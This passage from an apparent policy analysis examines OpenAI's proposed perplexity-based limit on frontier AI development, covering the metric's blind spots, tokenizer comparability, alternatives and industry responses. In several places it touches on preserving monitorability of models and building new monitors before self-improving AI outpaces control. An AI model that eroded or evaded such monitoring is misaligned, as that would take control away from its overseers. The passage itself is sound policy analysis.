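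The second principle is close to what companies already promise separately, but the first goes further, because it would keep a limit in place even if a model passed every safety test. The first also needs a comparison with people, which perplexity does not provide. How well a mathematician guesses the next token in a file of code is a poor measure of her mathematical ability. Somebody would have to decide what level of human ability a score of 0.70 corresponds to, and by Pachocki's own account nobody knows that until a model reaches that score.

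Most of the rule is still unspecified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the monitoring milestone similarly lacks a definition, a measurement and a verifier. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

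OpenAI could specify part of the milestone now by publishing the limit on lost monitorability that it kept private when it released Astra. Other developers would then have a specific limit to accept or dispute.

### Gains that the score misses

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not measure progress made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity.

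The omission is large. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 to a limit based only on perplexity, set between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. It would have blocked GPT-4.5 in early 2025, although OpenAI did not consider that model highly dangerous. It would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. It would also have missed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave those two models its first High ratings for biology while perplexity scores were flat.

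OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so this objection is not fatal. But the other evaluations would have to cover everything that post-training adds, and if they only test for particular abilities, they could again miss an ability that nobody has thought of.

The score has been more informative recently. Mowshowitz sees it improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

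These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much time is left. If GPT-5.2 scored about 0.9 in December 2025 and OpenAI had a model at 0.76 by late November 2026, the score fell by about 0.14 in eleven months. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, by around April 2027. This estimate relies on one reading of a chart and assumes a steady decline, although the score actually changes in steps as new models arrive. Still, a developer that wants a new kind of monitor ready by then should already be building it.

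### From a score to an ability

OpenAI's models got better at mathematics as their loss fell, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other. Mowshowitz asks how much of the link exists only because everything about the models improves over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, noted that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method from 2023 that treats a model's loss as a measure of how long its writing could pass for a person's. Liu combined this with the usual relationship between computing power and loss, and estimated that a model able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models were solving open mathematics problems for far less than that. A model can prove a theorem without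 perfectly imitating a whole paper, so the method was measuring something harder than the ability that mattered.

The scale is also uneven. Some text is unpredictable however capable the model is, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, for example, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the removable loss, while a step of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

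Other general measures have similar problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. It compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistician's assumptions. A limit can work without equal steps, just as a speed limit doesn't require each extra mile per hour to add the same amount of danger. But whoever sets the limit still has to know roughly where the danger begins, and a score can't show that for abilities nobody has seen.

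A low score doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Suppose two models each answer ten questions with two options. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.60. The second gives the right option 0.99 nine times and 0.40 once, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off and concludes that choosing the model with the lower perplexity will not always pick the more accurate one. This objection is weaker against a safety limit than against a quality ranking, because a confident model that is usually right may be capable enough to be dangerous.

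O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score can't predict what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would rather test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. Developers need such tests, but the tests depend on what testers think to look for. OpenAI proposed a general limit because such testing may not be enough.

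### Comparing one company's score with another's

A shared limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. Current scores are not, partly because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 320. One company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 400 tokens, so its model's average loss per token is 0.80. The other company's tokenizer cuts it into 320 longer tokens, so its model's average is 1.00. Under a limit of 0.90, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue.

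Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes instead of tokens. Both models would then score about 0.38 bits per byte. This corrects the calculation, but companies would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI used its own code, and Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. A broader test is possible. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 kinds of text. However, developers can train on a public test by accident or on purpose.

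The tokenizer problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the new tokens were harder to predict on average, the flat stretch would hide some real improvement.

He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Scores on company code could improve for reasons unrelated to general ability, for instance because newer models might have trained on more code in the same style. Nothing published shows that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out without access to the test.

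Microsoft has provided the only outside check so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested a base model called MAI-2 on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. The similar score from another company's model is weak evidence against an artefact. But Microsoft could run this check unusually easily. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) notes that the company owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032. Suleyman called his company's access to the test a special case.

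An agreed limit would also give developers close to it a reason to want a higher score, whereas they now try to make the score as low as possible. They could raise it by leaving certain material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards. An independent body could make this harder by choosing the test text, keeping it secret and running the test itself, but OpenAI has not proposed such a body.

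### Limits on computing power or on automated research

Training compute is easier to limit. A developer knows how much it will use before it starts, and outsiders can partly check the figure by counting chips. Microsoft publicly reported that it pretrained MAI-Base-2, apparently the model it scored at 0.819, on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days.

But the same amount of computing produces better models every year. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft claims that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese rival. If so, under a compute limit equal to what DeepSeek used, Microsoft could train a model that DeepSeek would need 4 to 12 times as much computing to match. Even a much smaller advantage would weaken a fixed limit within a few years. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that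 perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A perplexity limit would account for the pretraining efficiency gains that a compute limit misses.

A third option is to limit how much AI research AI does. This would most directly address the acceleration that worries Pachocki, but it is difficult to decide what to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Limits based on success rate, type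 of task or spending would take effect at different times, and none of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own threshold for automated research, which it reworded repeatedly.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and report such indicators, which is much weaker than a limit. Pachocki argues that perplexity would work however much of the research AI does, because it measures the resulting base model. That is an advantage if the breakthroughs come in pretraining, but if AI mainly finds better ways to train models after pretraining, perplexity could stay flat while abilities rise, as it did before 2026.

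### The employees' letter and Amodei's call to pace development

OpenAI's proposals came after months of calls for a slower pace, including the July letter from AI company employees to the US government. Constantin puts the number of signatories at 1,134, somewhat fewer than Fist and colleagues reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a July statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is probably the same letter, although the article attributes it to the companies.

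In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should cooperate to slow down and work on safety. He also called for government oversight and regulation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis responded in agreement the same day.

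Amodei asked for coordination on the pace of development, and Pachocki suggested a quantity that companies could coordinate on. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities but has not named a specific alternative metric. The two approaches could be combined, with a general score used to slow everyone down and capability tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

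Both raise problems under competition law. Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to develop AI more slowly than they would if they competed are giving customers less for their money. The plaintiffs also want AI to slow down for safety, but they object to powerful companies settling the terms privately.

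Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Companies may be able to share scores and safety research without an exemption, but a promise not to build anything below 0.70 would be a much more explicit agreement than the public exchange in September. President Trump is unlikely to help, since he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

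A limit would also have to include Chinese developers to last. Chinese state media dismissed the September call as a response to Chinese competition, and Amodei's essay did mention slowing China's progress. If leading American companies stopped at an agreed score and Chinese open-weight developers kept going, the Chinese developers might catch up in about half a year, judging by the recent lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. That could be enough time to improve a monitor, but perhaps not to invent a new kind of monitor.

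### Other companies' responses

Microsoft gave the clearest support. Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's decision to publish and committed Microsoft to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test. Committing to transparency is much less of a burden for a company than committing to stop.

Meta's response was less direct. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraints. He called for urgent progress on safety and security but did not endorse perplexity or a limit based on it.

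Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have responded publicly to the proposal by early December. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would publish their scores and called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR report on Anthropic already contained similar figures, though he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI's disclosure showed such figures could not be too commercially sensitive to release.

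Anthropic may have a legal reason for not publishing its scores. Mowshowitz explains that after selling shares to the public, the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, and that investors could ask why a newly published score was missing from its share prospectus. The prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Even if Anthropic publishes its scores after that date, readers could tell which company was closer to a shared limit only if Anthropic used the same test text as OpenAI and, if its tokenizer differs, measured its scores per byte.
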